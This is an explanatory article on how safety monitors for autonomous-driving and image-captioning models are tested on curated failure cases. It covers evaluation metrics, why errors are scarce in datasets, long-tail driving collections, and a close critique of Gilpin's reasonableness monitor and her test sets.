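# Testing safety monitors on curated failure cases in autonomous driving and image captioning

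## Safety monitors and how they are scored

A safety monitor is a component that watches another system's inputs, internal states or outputs and raises an alarm when something appears wrong. The monitored system is usually a machine-learning model whose reasoning nobody can read from its code, such as a self-driving car's planner, software that finds pedestrians in camera images, or an image captioner, which writes a sentence describing a picture. To test a monitor, researchers need cases in which the model is wrong, but these models are right most of the time, so ordinary data contain few such cases. Researchers therefore build test sets from curated cases, which are items written, altered, staged or selected to show a failure.

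Safety monitors are older than machine learning. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes their two jobs as detecting an error and triggering a corrective action, and gives the example of a mobile robot in a factory that must not run into people. Engineers can meet that aim with a simple check that compares the robot's braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle. This check works badly for a car because a laser signal alone does not distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, so an emergency brake that relied on it would have to stop for everything. The car needs a camera and a neural network to tell them apart, and a safety monitor then has to check the network's output.

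The computer scientist Leilani Gilpin built a monitor for this situation. She started from the idea, in Gilpin (2018), *Reasonableness Monitors*, that each part of a machine should be able to explain what its neighbours are doing, and that a missing explanation is evidence of a fault. In one example, a car plans to move while a pedestrian is in the road. The monitor compares the plan with rules of the road and returns a verdict with a reason, which Gilpin (2019), in *Monitoring Opaque Learning Systems*, gives as "Since there is a pedestrian in the road, move is unreasonable." In the other example, the monitor flags the caption "a mailbox crosses the street" because, according to its commonsense knowledge, a mailbox is an object and objects do not move by themselves.

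The monitor has no correct answer to compare with in either example. The captioning monitor does not use the photograph. This is normal in monitoring. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 academic and industry works, notes that true labels are often unavailable once a system is in use, so engineers rely on indirect signs, such as a change in the incoming data. But to score a monitor, somebody must know whether the output was wrong for every test item.

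### Three types of monitor

Monitors differ in where they check for problems. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into three types and tries one of each on the same task, finding the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft.

Monitors of operating conditions check whether the system is being used in the conditions it was designed for, known as its operational design domain. For a car, these conditions might cover weather, time of day and permitted areas. In the runway experiment, the monitor reads the aircraft's position and attitude and rejects any image taken outside fixed ranges, such as more than 3 nautical miles out or with the wings rolled more than 10 degrees.

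Out-of-distribution monitors check whether an input resembles the model's training data. Dario and colleagues measure four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. The monitor rejects an image if any of the four values lies in the extreme tail of those for the training images.

Out-of-model-scope monitors, as Dario and colleagues call them, look for anomalies in what the model does with the input. Their own monitor records the values in the detector's last internal layer for detections that were correct in training, groups these values and draws a box around each group. It treats a value outside all the boxes as a sign of error. This type also includes any monitor that checks the model's finished output, such as Gilpin's.

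Only the last type examines the model. The other two can run before the model processes the image, which is convenient but means that they reject inputs the model would have handled. Ferreira and colleagues make this criticism of much of the research on out-of-distribution detection, arguing that an input's familiarity is not a reliable guide to its safety. They want researchers to judge a monitor by whether it detects incorrect predictions, regardless of the input.

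### Unreasonable, incorrect and unsafe outputs

"Wrong" can still mean several things. An output is *unreasonable* if it conflicts with common sense or the rules of the road, regardless of the actual scene. It is *incorrect* if it is not true of the actual scene, even if it is plausible. It is *unsafe* if acting on it is likely to create a hazard. The three are easy to confuse because one output can meet more than one definition. The mailbox caption is probably both unreasonable and incorrect, and the plan to drive at a pedestrian is both unreasonable and unsafe. But an output can also meet one definition without meeting the others.

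A monitor that reads only the caption cannot catch a reasonable caption attached to the wrong picture, such as one about a man looking at his phone beside a motorcycle attached to a photograph of an empty beach. Gilpin (2020) names this as a limit of her method in her doctoral thesis, *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, and regards checking a caption against its picture as a much harder problem. The monitor can also flag a true caption. A hurricane can push a mailbox across a street, and Gilpin's monitor accepts a caption describing this if it mentions the hurricane. It would flag an accurate caption of the same scene that left the hurricane out.

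Suppose a car's perception software mistakes a person pictured in a bus advertisement for a pedestrian in the road. A plan to move would then be unreasonable given what the software reported, even though it would endanger nobody.

*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives recent examples of outputs that a driving model really produced. The model is Alpamayo 1.5, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA that takes in camera images and text and produces a short written reasoning and a driving trajectory. In one case, the model wrote that the car should keep its distance from the vehicle directly ahead in its lane, when that vehicle was in the next lane. The reasoning is incorrect, but keeping a distance is hardly dangerous. In another case, the model wrote that the car should nudge left and overtake when another car was coming the other way. That is unsafe, but a reader couldn't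 tell from the sentence alone.

The first kind of mistake was far more common. Of 150 written reasonings, 43 contained a claim about the scene that was false or unsupported by the camera images, and 7 proposed an unsafe manoeuvre. At most six reasonings contained two kinds of mistake, so at least 37 of the 43 accompanied a manoeuvre that was safe in the actual scene.

What a monitor looks for therefore matters as much as how well it looks. Yu and colleagues built monitors for a further kind of fault, a trajectory that does not do what the written reasoning announces. By their own hand labels, 26 of the 100 pairs with sound reasoning were inconsistent in this way, and 7 of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, against 2 of the 74 consistent ones. Inconsistency is evidently a warning sign. But a flawless detector of inconsistency, put to work as a detector of danger, would raise 19 alarms over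 harmless trajectories and miss two of the nine unsafe ones. (Nine is a small number, and the percentages that follow from it are rough.)

Gilpin makes a related distinction, taken from software engineering, between errors and failures. An error is an incorrect state inside the system. It becomes a failure when it shows in the system's outward behaviour and has consequences. Most errors never become failures, and a monitor that stopped the car for every error would make the car useless.

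### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Once researchers have decided what counts as wrong, each test case has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the case is wrong and whether the monitor flags it. For her caption test, for example, Gilpin wrote 100 short descriptions, half reasonable and half unreasonable, and her monitor misjudged 18.

| | Monitor raises an alarm | Monitor stays silent |
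|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable description (50) | 42 hits | 8 misses |
| Reasonable description (50) | 10 false alarms | 40 correct passes |

The usual measures are all ratios of these four numbers.

- *Recall* is the share of real errors that the monitor flags: 42 of 50, or 84%.
- The *false alarm rate* is the share of acceptable cases that it flags: 10 of 50, or 20%.
- *Precision* is the share of alarms that are real errors: 42 of 52, or 81%.
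- *F1* combines precision and recall in one figure, their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.82. It is high only if both are high.
- *Prevalence* is the share of all cases that are errors. Here it is 50%, because Gilpin wrote the set that way.
- *Accuracy* is the share of all cases that the monitor judges correctly: 82 of 100.

Accuracy is the most familiar of these and the least useful when errors are rare. Suppose one case in a thousand is an error. A monitor that never raises an alarm then has an accuracy of 99.9% and a recall of zero. Gilpin's monitor, if it kept its recall of 84% and its false alarm rate of 20%, would have an accuracy of about 80% on the same data, nearly 20 points lower.

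This can happen even when errors are not very rare. In the runway experiment, the detector was wrong on about 20% of 2,212 test images. Dario and colleagues report hits, misses and false alarms as shares of all images, and call them safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. A false alarm reduces availability because rejecting the image leaves the pilot without a service that would have worked. Their figures convert into the measures above as follows.

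| Runway monitor | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 22% | 0.23 | 69% |
| Out-of-distribution | 20% | 19% | 21% | 0.21 | 69% |
| Model's own behaviour | 20% | 8% | 38% | 0.26 | 77% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% | 24% | 0.32 | 58% |
| No alarms at all | 0% | 0% | none | 0 | 80% |

Using no monitor gives the best accuracy and using all three gives the worst, but F1 ranks these two options the other way round. An engineer needs to know that the combination catches about half of the errors and discards well over a third of the good images, which she can't learn from either score alone. Dario and colleagues consider this loss of availability too great for safety-critical systems.

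Alarms raised at random would have a precision of 20%, because the detector fails on 20% of the images. The monitor of operating conditions had a precision of 22%, and the out-of-distribution monitor 21%. On these images, their alarms carried almost no information about whether the detector had made a mistake, much as one would expect from Ferreira and colleagues' argument. However, a monitor of operating conditions is meant to reject images from outside the agreed ranges even when the detector succeeds on them. The monitor that used the model's internals did clearly better, with a precision of 38%.

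Even a recall of 100% is uninformative without the false alarm rate. Dario and colleagues also ran the monitors on artificially degraded images. With the mildest level of random noise, the out-of-distribution monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting 99.8% of all images. They argue that such degradation is uncommon in practice and that a high rejection rate is acceptable when it occurs, which may be true for noise.

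F1 guards against this to some extent, and Yu and colleagues use it to compare their monitors. Giving the monitor lane information as well as the trajectory's coordinates raised F1 from between 0.56 and 0.62 to between 0.65 and 0.82, depending on which language model did the judging. F1 gives misses and false alarms the same weight, although on the road a miss may lead to a collision and a false alarm to a needless stop. F1 also depends on the make-up of the test set. A monitor that flags everything would get an F1 of 0.67 on Gilpin's evenly split captions, but only 0.41 on Yu and colleagues' 100 pairs with sound reasoning, where 26% are inconsistent, so a score of 0.65 would be poor on the captions but respectable on the pairs.

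Recall and the false alarm rate do not have this weakness, because each uses only one row of the table. Recall uses the errors, and the false alarm rate uses the acceptable cases. Precision uses both rows, so it falls as errors become rarer. The makers of a curated set choose how common errors are in it, so readers need to know where the cases came from to interpret a score.

Researchers obtain failure cases in several ways. They write them by hand, as Gilpin did with her captions. They insert errors into correct data, for example by swapping the label on an object in a driving dataset. They photograph roads with unusual objects on them, or collect such photographs. They stage failures in a simulator or on a test track; Gilpin's thesis includes a simulated version of the accident in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. Or they run a model, record a varied sample of its outputs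 and mark by hand which ones are wrong, as Yu and colleagues did with Alpamayo. Researchers do this laborious work because recorded data cover only a small part of what can happen on a road and, as Ferreira and colleagues note, under-represent rare conditions.

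## Why erroneous cases are scarce in driving and captioning data

Errors are scarce in driving and captioning data for two reasons. Dangerous events seldom happen on the road, so even a long recording contains few of them. The people who build datasets also correct or discard the mistakes they find, because the data are meant to show a model the right answer. More driving would, at least in principle, yield more dangerous events, but it would not restore the errors that annotators remove.

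### How far a car must drive to meet a failure

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to cover before test drives alone could show that they were safe. In the United States in 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles of human driving. If a fleet's true death rate per mile is F, the probability that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, testers need a clean record so long that a fleet with the human rate would achieve it only 5% of the time:

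n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover this distance. This is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to measure a failure rate to within 20%, and to show that the cars fail 20% less often than people. Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so measuring their rates takes fewer miles.

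| What testers want to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human rate (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

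Kalra and Paddock studied how to prove that a car is safe, but their figures also apply to collecting recordings of failures. At the fatality rate of human drivers, collecting a hundred fatal failures would take about 9 billion miles of driving, and more if the car were safer than a human driver.

### The curse of rarity

Even a researcher who has recorded some rare events may find it hard to train a model on them. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) argue that safety-critical events are so infrequent that most samples carry very little information about them, a problem they call the curse of rarity. They attribute the difficulty to the low probability of the events combined with the huge number of things that can vary, such as the weather, the road layout and other people's behaviour. They consider the shape of the distribution, which engineers often describe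 as a "long tail" of unusual situations, irrelevant to the problem.

The formal argument starts from how training changes a neural network's parameters in small steps. At each step, the algorithm takes a batch of samples, calculates for each one how a parameter should change to improve the result, and averages these changes. Let Y be the change calculated from one sample, and μ the average of Y over all possible data. The batch average is an estimate of μ, and the argument concerns how noisy this estimate is.

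Liu and Feng divide the data into ordinary events and critical events, with the critical events making up a share ρ of the total. They make two assumptions:

- The suggestions from ordinary events cancel out on average, so only the critical events contribute to μ.
- The size of a suggestion, measured by Y², is on average the same in critical events as in the data as a whole.

One can then estimate μ in two ways, either by averaging Y over the whole batch or by setting Y to zero for every ordinary sample before averaging. Both estimates are right on average. To compare their variances, let B be 1 for a critical sample and 0 for an ordinary one, and write E for the average over all data. Then:

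Var(Y·B) = E(Y²·B) − μ² = ρ·E(Y²) − μ² ≤ ρ·(E(Y²) − μ²) = ρ·Var(Y)

The inequality holds because ρ is at most 1. The estimate from the whole batch therefore has a variance at least 1/ρ times as large as the estimate from the critical events. An earlier version of the article, Liu and Feng (2022), gives one in a million as an example of ρ, which makes the variance at least a million times larger. (The published version describes this growth as exponential, but only because it measures rarity on a logarithmic scale.)

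The noise comes from the ordinary samples. Suppose that one sample in 1,000 is critical and always contributes +1, while each ordinary sample contributes +1 or −1 with equal probability. A batch of 10,000 samples contains about 10 critical ones, which add 10 to the total. The ordinary samples add zero on average, but in any one batch their sum is typically off by about 100 in either direction, which hides the critical samples' contribution. That contribution equals the typical size of the noise only when the batch reaches a million samples. If the ordinary samples are set to zero, the total for a batch of 10,000 is about 10, give or take 3.

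More ordinary driving therefore helps little, because it adds critical events only at the rate ρ and adds noise with every sample. According to Liu and Feng, ordinary cases in safety-critical perception tasks often outnumber critical ones by more than a million to one, whereas the usual methods for unbalanced data work for ratios of up to about a thousand to one. The ratio is even higher for failures that develop over time. Mistaking one object for another in a single video frame may do no harm, but a run of such frames can lead to a crash, and runs are much rarer than single mistakes. The problem also gets harder as the car improves, because a better car produces fewer critical events to learn from.

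Liu and Feng say that their assumptions simplify the theory and need not hold exactly in practice. Their main example is a program that learns to make simulated traffic behave dangerously around the car under test. The first assumption is plausible there, because such a program can learn little from ordinary traffic. It is less plausible for a monitor, which must also learn not to flag acceptable cases. A monitor trained only on errors could get a perfect score by flagging everything. Liu and Feng (2022) make a similar point about training the car itself, which needs near misses as well as crashes because it has to learn what avoiding a crash looks like. The argument therefore supports raising the share of errors in a monitor's training data, but not discarding everything else. Anyone who raises the share of errors in a test set also has to weight the results back to realistic proportions.

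The argument is also about dangerous events, but ordinary mistakes can be quite common, as they were for the runway detector and for Alpamayo. Rarity on the road therefore does not explain why datasets contain so few ordinary mistakes.

### Datasets that people have cleaned

nuScenes is a public driving dataset of 1,000 short scenes from Boston and Singapore, in which each object has a box around it and a label. Gilpin used it in her thesis partly because it includes dense traffic and difficult situations. But it contained no failures for her system to explain. She describes self-driving datasets as hand-curated, with error-free labels and boxes, and adds that the driving in them is smooth and free of egregious mistakes.

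With so many labels, some are probably wrong, but human annotators made those mistakes. A monitor has to catch a perception system's mistakes, which may look quite different. An annotator might overlook a distant cyclist, for example, but is unlikely to label the same pedestrian a vehicle in one frame and a bicycle in the next.

Researchers clean datasets because they use the labels both to train models and to score them. A model trained on a wrong label would learn the wrong thing, and a correct detection scored against that label would count as a mistake. But cleaning also removes the errors that a safety monitor is meant to find.

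In 2020, Gilpin therefore looked for a perception model whose real mistakes she could examine. She considered the nuScenes competitions, but their test sets were private and most of the leading entrants had not released their code. She found many trained models, but none for the nuScenes tasks, so she inserted errors into the dataset herself. Researchers can now run a driving model and study its mistakes directly, as Yu and colleagues did with Alpamayo.

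In captioning, errors are scarce almost entirely because of how people build datasets. Microsoft's Common Objects in Context (COCO), a collection of captioned photographs, is a standard source of training captions. People wrote these captions when asked to describe each photograph, although Gilpin's thesis calls them machine-generated. People describing a picture in front of them rarely mention things that are not there. A model or monitor trained on COCO therefore has almost no wrong captions to learn from.

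Unlike a road accident, which a camera can record, a wrong caption exists only once a person or a captioner writes it. Running a captioner is cheap and puts nobody at risk, so the main cost is paying people to check the captions against the pictures.

### What the shortage does to a learned monitor

A monitor that learns from data needs examples of errors, and these are hard to collect. If one output in a thousand is wrong, a team that pays people to check 100,000 outputs gets about 100 errors, and only a handful of each kind if the errors vary. Gilpin's reasonableness monitor doesn't need such examples because it relies on a commonsense database and a set of rules.

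Training on these data can easily produce a monitor that never raises an alarm, since even a false alarm rate of 1% causes about ten times as many misjudgements as missing every erroneous case. To prevent this, the team has to penalise misses more heavily than false alarms during training instead of simply minimising the number of misjudgements.

A team can also train the monitor on normal cases alone and have it raise an alarm when a new case looks different enough. To define "different enough", the team can choose a threshold that, say, 1% of normal cases exceed. This sets the false alarm rate, provided that conditions in use stay the same, but the recall remains unknown because normal cases do not show where the errors lie. The out-of-distribution monitor in the runway experiment had thresholds of this sort, and nobody could have worked out its low recall from the training images.

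Finally, the team needs errors to test the monitor on. The recall of Gilpin's monitor was measured on only 50 unreasonable descriptions, so its margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Halving this margin takes about 200 errors. At one error per thousand outputs, people would have to check some 200,000 outputs to find them. To have 95% confidence that its monitor misses fewer than 1% of errors, a team would need 299 errors by the formula that Kalra and Paddock used for cars, and the monitor would have to catch every one.

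Measuring a monitor's recall requires checking outputs it did not flag, because the errors it missed are among them. Checking only the flagged outputs would take much less work, but it would measure only precision.

### Long-tail driving datasets

Since 2025, several groups have tried to make up for the shortage by deliberately collecting unusual driving scenes, often called edge cases. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, define an edge case as a new or rare situation that still needs specific design attention because a full-scale fleet would encounter it often enough to cause problems. They note that common situations dominate the training data, so the systems perform best in routine driving.

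Waymo, which operates self-driving cars, has published one of the most selective of these collections. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 20-second driving segments, intended for models that plan a trajectory directly from camera images. Waymo found them by searching its driving logs with hand-written rules and a language model that can interpret images. The search covered situations such as a cyclist losing control, furniture or animals on the road, a flooded street, and an emergency vehicle blocking the way.

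Xu and colleagues report that the automatic search kept 6,888 of 6,391,012 miles of recent logs, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers then kept about 30% of that, leaving roughly 0.03% of the original distance. The paper calls this the frequency of the selected events, but it is a share of miles from one set of logs, and it measures how often the cars met an unusual scene, not how often they made a mistake. Unusual scenes are also far more common than serious failures. At the death rate for human drivers, 6.4 million miles would result in an average of 0.07 deaths.

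To check that the scenes in their dataset, WOD-E2E, were unusual, Xu and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, to rate the rarity of scenes in several driving datasets from 0 to 100. WOD-E2E scored clearly highest, averaging around 93 for its rarest tenth. This is weak evidence, because Waymo had also used Gemini to find some of the scenes.

"Long-tail" can also refer to much more common situations. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces KITScenes LongTail, a set of 1,000 nine-second scenarios. Some show accidents, road closures, construction zones or bad weather. The rest show types of driving outside the most frequent ones in nuScenes, which together make up 80% of its data. Overtaking, changing lanes and driving at night all count as long-tail by this standard, even though 12% of scenarios take place at night, which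 is 400 times the share of driving that Waymo kept.

Combining existing datasets does not yield enough rare cases. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) describes an attempt to merge 14 widely used driving datasets with language annotations into a collection of about a million items. Police officers and geese were still extremely rare in it, and the paper reports that WOD-E2E was added because there was too little long-tail data. This is expected from Liu and Feng's argument, since each additional ordinary dataset contributes mostly ordinary scenes.

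These collections give a monitor harder scenes, but its task is to find errors. Rahmani and colleagues distinguish anomalies from edge cases. A strange object far from the road is an anomaly but poses no challenge to the car, whereas high speed, poor visibility and a sharp bend are each normal but can together form a dangerous edge case. Neither category indicates what the system did. A car may handle a flooded street well, and many of Waymo's recordings show a vehicle already braking or steering to avoid the hazard.

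WOD-E2E does contain some bad driving, as trajectories that no car drove. For a critical moment in each scene, a prediction model generates up to 64 possible trajectories. Human raters choose three that represent different behaviours and score each from 0 to 10, deducting two points for a major fault, such as a near miss or a broken traffic law, and one for a minor fault, such as needless braking. At least one of the three must be good. Many of the others score below 6, the minimum for a trajectory to count as safe and feasible.

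A researcher could test a monitor on these low-rated trajectories. Waymo has released the ratings for 479 scenes, which gives at most 958 trajectories besides the good one in each scene. But the raters pick them for variety, so the count doesn't show how often a planner would choose something similar.

The benchmark score that Waymo derives from the ratings is even less informative about errors. A model's trajectory gets the score of the rated trajectory it matches best, reduced according to the distance between them, with a minimum of 4. One model received a 4 for turning right where every rated trajectory turned left, but a harmless manoeuvre that the raters had not included would get the same score. The best entry that Xu and colleagues describe averaged 7.99, and nobody can tell from this average how many of its trajectories were dangerous.

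Tesla has proposed a "shadow mode", in which software compares what the automated system would have done with what the human driver did and picks out the events where they differ. This comes closer to finding errors than searching for unusual scenes, but the human may be the one who is wrong, or both choices may be fine. Liu and Feng note that the literature gives no details of how shadow mode works.

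Errors also occur in ordinary scenes, which a search for unusual driving would miss. For example, Alpamayo mistook a vehicle in the next lane for one in its own lane. To find such errors, someone also has to run the model on everyday driving and compare its outputs with the scene.

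## Test cases written by hand

Writing an error by hand is the easiest way to obtain one. Gilpin tested her reasonableness monitor on sentences and driving plans she wrote herself, because she had no deployed system that could supply real ones. In a later tutorial, *XAI and Knowledge Graphs*, she also argues for constructing failures because it would be unethical to drive a car into bad situations just to record what goes wrong. Her monitor is simple enough to work through on paper, so a reader can see what each test case checks.

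### From a sentence to a verdict

The monitor takes a sentence with at least a subject and a verb, such as "a mailbox crosses the street". A standard language-processing program labels each word as a noun, verb, preposition and so on, and a set of patterns groups the words into phrases. Here, the mailbox is the actor, crossing is the action, and the street is where the movement leads.

The monitor then replaces the verb with a more general action. Gilpin took these actions from Roger Schank, an AI researcher who proposed in the 1970s that a small number of basic acts, called conceptual primitives, could represent the meaning of a sentence in any language. She needed only the physical ones:

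- INGEST: take in food or drink
- EXPEL: push something out of the body
- GRASP: take hold of something
- PROPEL: apply a force to something
- MOVE: move a part of one's own body
- PTRANS: change location

The monitor treats the last two as one primitive, called MOVE below.

To match a verb to a primitive, the monitor uses ConceptNet, a free database of commonsense knowledge made up of words and phrases joined by labelled links, such as an "IsA" link from "car" to "vehicle". For each primitive, Gilpin chose one or more everyday words as anchor points, for example "eat" and "drink" for INGEST, "hit" for PROPEL, and "go" for MOVE. The monitor follows the IsA links from the verb and picks the primitive whose anchor point is the fewest steps away. For example, it matches "cross" to MOVE. Gilpin chose the anchor points partly for how well ConceptNet covers them. She added "eat" and "drink" because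 "ingest" has very few links.

The monitor sorts nouns in a similar way, into people, animals, vehicles and so on. Gilpin then specified which kinds of thing can perform each action and which can undergo it. These are the main entries in her table of constraints:

| Kind of thing | Can be the actor of | Can be the object of |
|---|---|---|
| Person | INGEST, EXPEL, GRASP, MOVE, PROPEL | GRASP, MOVE, PROPEL |
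| Animal | INGEST, EXPEL, GRASP, MOVE, PROPEL | INGEST, GRASP, MOVE, PROPEL |
| Vehicle | INGEST, EXPEL, GRASP, MOVE, PROPEL | MOVE, PROPEL |
| Plant | nothing | INGEST, GRASP, MOVE, PROPEL |
| Other object | GRASP | INGEST, GRASP, MOVE, PROPEL |
| Weather | PROPEL | nothing |

A mailbox belongs under "other object", which cannot be the actor of MOVE, so the sentence is unreasonable. Vehicles can move because Gilpin assumes a person is controlling them. "A man pushes the wind" breaks a constraint on the object instead. A man can propel things, but no one can propel the wind.

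Context can change the monitor's judgment from unreasonable to reasonable. In "a mailbox crosses the street in a hurricane", the monitor recognises "in a hurricane" as an extreme condition. Gilpin entered hurricanes, earthquakes, tornadoes and floods by hand instead of relying on ConceptNet. A hurricane can move objects, so the monitor changes the action from MOVE to PROPEL. The sentence is then reasonable because weather can be the actor of PROPEL and a mailbox can be its object.

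Finally, the monitor turns the constraint that decided the case into an explanation. Gilpin's talk slides, *Self-Explanation and Self-Driving*, show the output for both sentences. Without the hurricane, the explanation is that a mailbox "cannot move on its own". When the hurricane is included, the explanation keeps this point but adds that "a hurricane can propel a stationary object to move".

A second version of the monitor also handles driving plans. In *A Self-Monitoring Framework for Opaque Machines*, Gilpin and Kagal (2019) added the actions of yielding, moving, stopping and turning, and extended the context to traffic lights, pedestrians and weather. The rules come from the Massachusetts driver's manual. Gilpin wrote a script that picked out sentences containing words such as "if" and "because" and turned them into 221 candidate rules, of which she kept 90. Her thesis combines several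 such monitors, one for each part of a car.

### The two test sets

Gilpin wrote her 100 scene descriptions for the first version of the monitor and varied the subjects, verbs, objects and contexts. By her count, they average 4.47 words and use only 57 different words, including 14 verbs and 35 nouns. Twenty-three contain a prepositional phrase, which is where the monitor looks for context such as a hurricane.

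For the driving plans, she listed all 24 combinations of four light states (red, yellow, green or no light), three motions (move forward, turn or stop) and the presence or absence of a pedestrian. In both sets, she labelled each case as reasonable or unreasonable and compared the monitor's classification with her label. According to Gilpin and Kagal, the two matched for 82% of the descriptions and all of the driving plans.

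### Where the mistakes came from

Gilpin traced each of the 18 mistakes on the descriptions to its cause.

| | ConceptNet | Parser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable description flagged | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Unreasonable description passed | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 14 | 4 | 18 |

The parser, which splits the sentence into phrases, caused four mistakes. ConceptNet caused the other 14, which Gilpin blames on its poorly defined links. Her best example is "a hamburger crossing the street", which the monitor passed as reasonable because "a hamburger is an animal that can move on its own". ConceptNet correctly links "hamburger" to "food" but wrongly links "food" to "animal". The monitor followed both links, classed the hamburger as an animal, and then applied its constraints correctly.

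The same bad link had already caused the opposite kind of mistake. Gilpin's slides show an earlier version of the monitor rejecting "a penguin eats food". That version looked for conflicts between the ConceptNet entries for each noun. It classed food as an animal that lives in the refrigerator, and since penguins live in Antarctica, it found that the two could not be in the same place.

One faulty link can therefore cause a miss or a false alarm, depending on how the monitor uses it. In the version with primitives, a noun passes if ConceptNet links it to any permitted kind of thing. An extra link then tends to let unreasonable sentences through. A missing link tends to cause false alarms, because something that can move may not be classed as a person, animal or vehicle.

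The table of constraints has obvious gaps, even though none of the 18 mistakes was due to the constraints themselves. It allows a vehicle to be the actor of INGEST and a plant to be its object, so the monitor would presumably accept "a truck eats a tree". It also allows an object to be the actor of GRASP and a person to be its object, so the monitor would presumably accept "a mailbox grabs a pedestrian". Gilpin's text partly contradicts the table here. It requires anything that grasps to be able to move or apply a force, and a rule for the second version requires eating to involve a mouth or stomach. If the test set had contained such sentences, some of the mistakes would probably have been due to the constraints. Gilpin wrote both the constraints and the sentences, so she could easily have overlooked the same possibility in both.

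### What a perfect score on 24 cases means

Gilpin and Kagal say the perfect score makes sense because the number of rules and combinations is limited. They expect the monitor to be less accurate once it needs more complex rules for a working vehicle.

The 24 cases are every situation that can arise from these three conditions, so the result is exact for those situations but gives no error rate for any others. If the cases were a random sample of driving situations, the score would be weak evidence. By the formula that Kalra and Paddock used for test drives, 24 correct verdicts in a row would only rule out error rates above about 12%, with 95% confidence.

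Even within the grid, some cases have no clear answer. Suppose the light is red, the car plans to turn, and there is no pedestrian. Massachusetts allows right turns on red, but has different rules for left turns, and signs forbid right turns on red at most intersections in the Boston area. The grid does not include signs or distinguish left turns from right. In one of its explanations, the monitor treats going as inconsistent with a yellow light because yellow means "stop if safe". But going may be safer for a car that is about to enter the intersection at speed, and the grid does not include speed or distance either. Someone has to choose an answer for these cases. If the same person writes the rule and the label, the two will usually agree even if the choice was a bad one.

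A perfect score therefore shows that the program applies the rules as their author intended. This is useful to know because the rules can conflict. When the light is green but a pedestrian is in the road, the rule about lights favours going and the rule about pedestrians forbids it, and the monitor has to give priority to the pedestrian. But the score does not show that the rules are adequate for driving, since it would have been the same if Gilpin had misread the manual and repeated her mistake in the labels.

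Adding conditions makes the grid more realistic but soon makes it too large to label by hand. Ten more yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the road is wet or a cyclist is alongside, would turn 24 cases into 24,576. A program would probably have to label them, and it would need rules of its own.

### What 82% on 100 descriptions means

The score on the descriptions is more informative, if only because the monitor could fail on them. A monitor that guessed would get about 50 right on an evenly split set, so 82 is far more than luck would explain.

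The monitor's accuracy on other descriptions is harder to estimate from this score, because Gilpin made up the 100 sentences rather than drawing them from a larger collection. If they had been a random sample, the monitor's accuracy on the whole collection would probably lie between about 73% and 88% (a 95% confidence interval). That interval accounts for chance in which sentences are drawn, and no formula gives the margin of error for sentences that somebody made up.

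Even treated as a sample, the set would provide fewer independent tests than it has sentences, because the sentences share words. There are only 14 verbs, so each appears in about seven sentences on average, and many of the nouns must also recur. If ConceptNet links one of these words wrongly, the monitor may misjudge several sentences for the same reason. The 14 mistakes due to ConceptNet could therefore come from far fewer bad links. Replacing a few nouns might move the score by several points in either direction.

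Gilpin had written the test set for the first version of the monitor, so she already knew it when she tested the second. Developers who know the test cases can raise a program's score without improving the program, often without noticing. Nothing suggests that Gilpin tuned the monitor to her sentences, and the hamburger example looks more like an attempt to break it. A score may be too low for ordinary captions if the author looks for weak points, or too high if she thinks in terms of her own rules. Readers cannot tell from the 82% score which effect was stronger.

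The descriptions may also contain a shortcut, a feature that reveals the answer without the intended check. In Gilpin's examples, the unreasonable sentences tend to have lifeless subjects (a mailbox, a wall, a laptop, a hamburger). A program that looked only at the subject and flagged anything that was not a person, an animal or a vehicle would be right about all four without using the primitives. Running such a program on the 100 descriptions would show how much of the score depends on the rest of the monitor. Sentences like the one with the hurricane make the shortcut less reliable, because the subject is the same but the correct answer is different.

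All of these doubts arise because one person chose the constraints, the cases and the labels. Researchers could avoid much of the problem by asking people who have never seen the constraints to write the sentences, and others to label them. Disagreements between the labellers would also show which sentences have no agreed answer. Gilpin considers a yes-or-no verdict too crude and would prefer a score for how reasonable a description is.

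### Whether the explanations convince people

Gilpin also tested the monitor's explanations. She recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to rate 40 explanations from 1 (not convincing) to 5 (very convincing). Twenty of the explanations were about driving plans and 20 were about scene descriptions. Each group had 10 "reasonable" verdicts and 10 "unreasonable" ones.

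The average rating was 3.94, and all four groups averaged above 3.5. People found explanations slightly more convincing for "reasonable" verdicts than for "unreasonable" ones, and for scenes than for driving plans, but neither difference was statistically significant. Gilpin suggests that people may favour positive statements and be less familiar with traffic rules.

These ratings are evidence that the monitor writes clear and sensible sentences, but not that it detects errors. The participants judged how convincing an explanation was, and a wrong verdict can have a convincing explanation. "A yellow light means stop if safe, so it is unreasonable to go" sounds fine to somebody who does not know how fast the car is travelling. The hamburger case is unusual because its explanation contains an obvious falsehood. Few participants would notice a false premise about something less familiar, such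 as the braking distance of a loaded truck.

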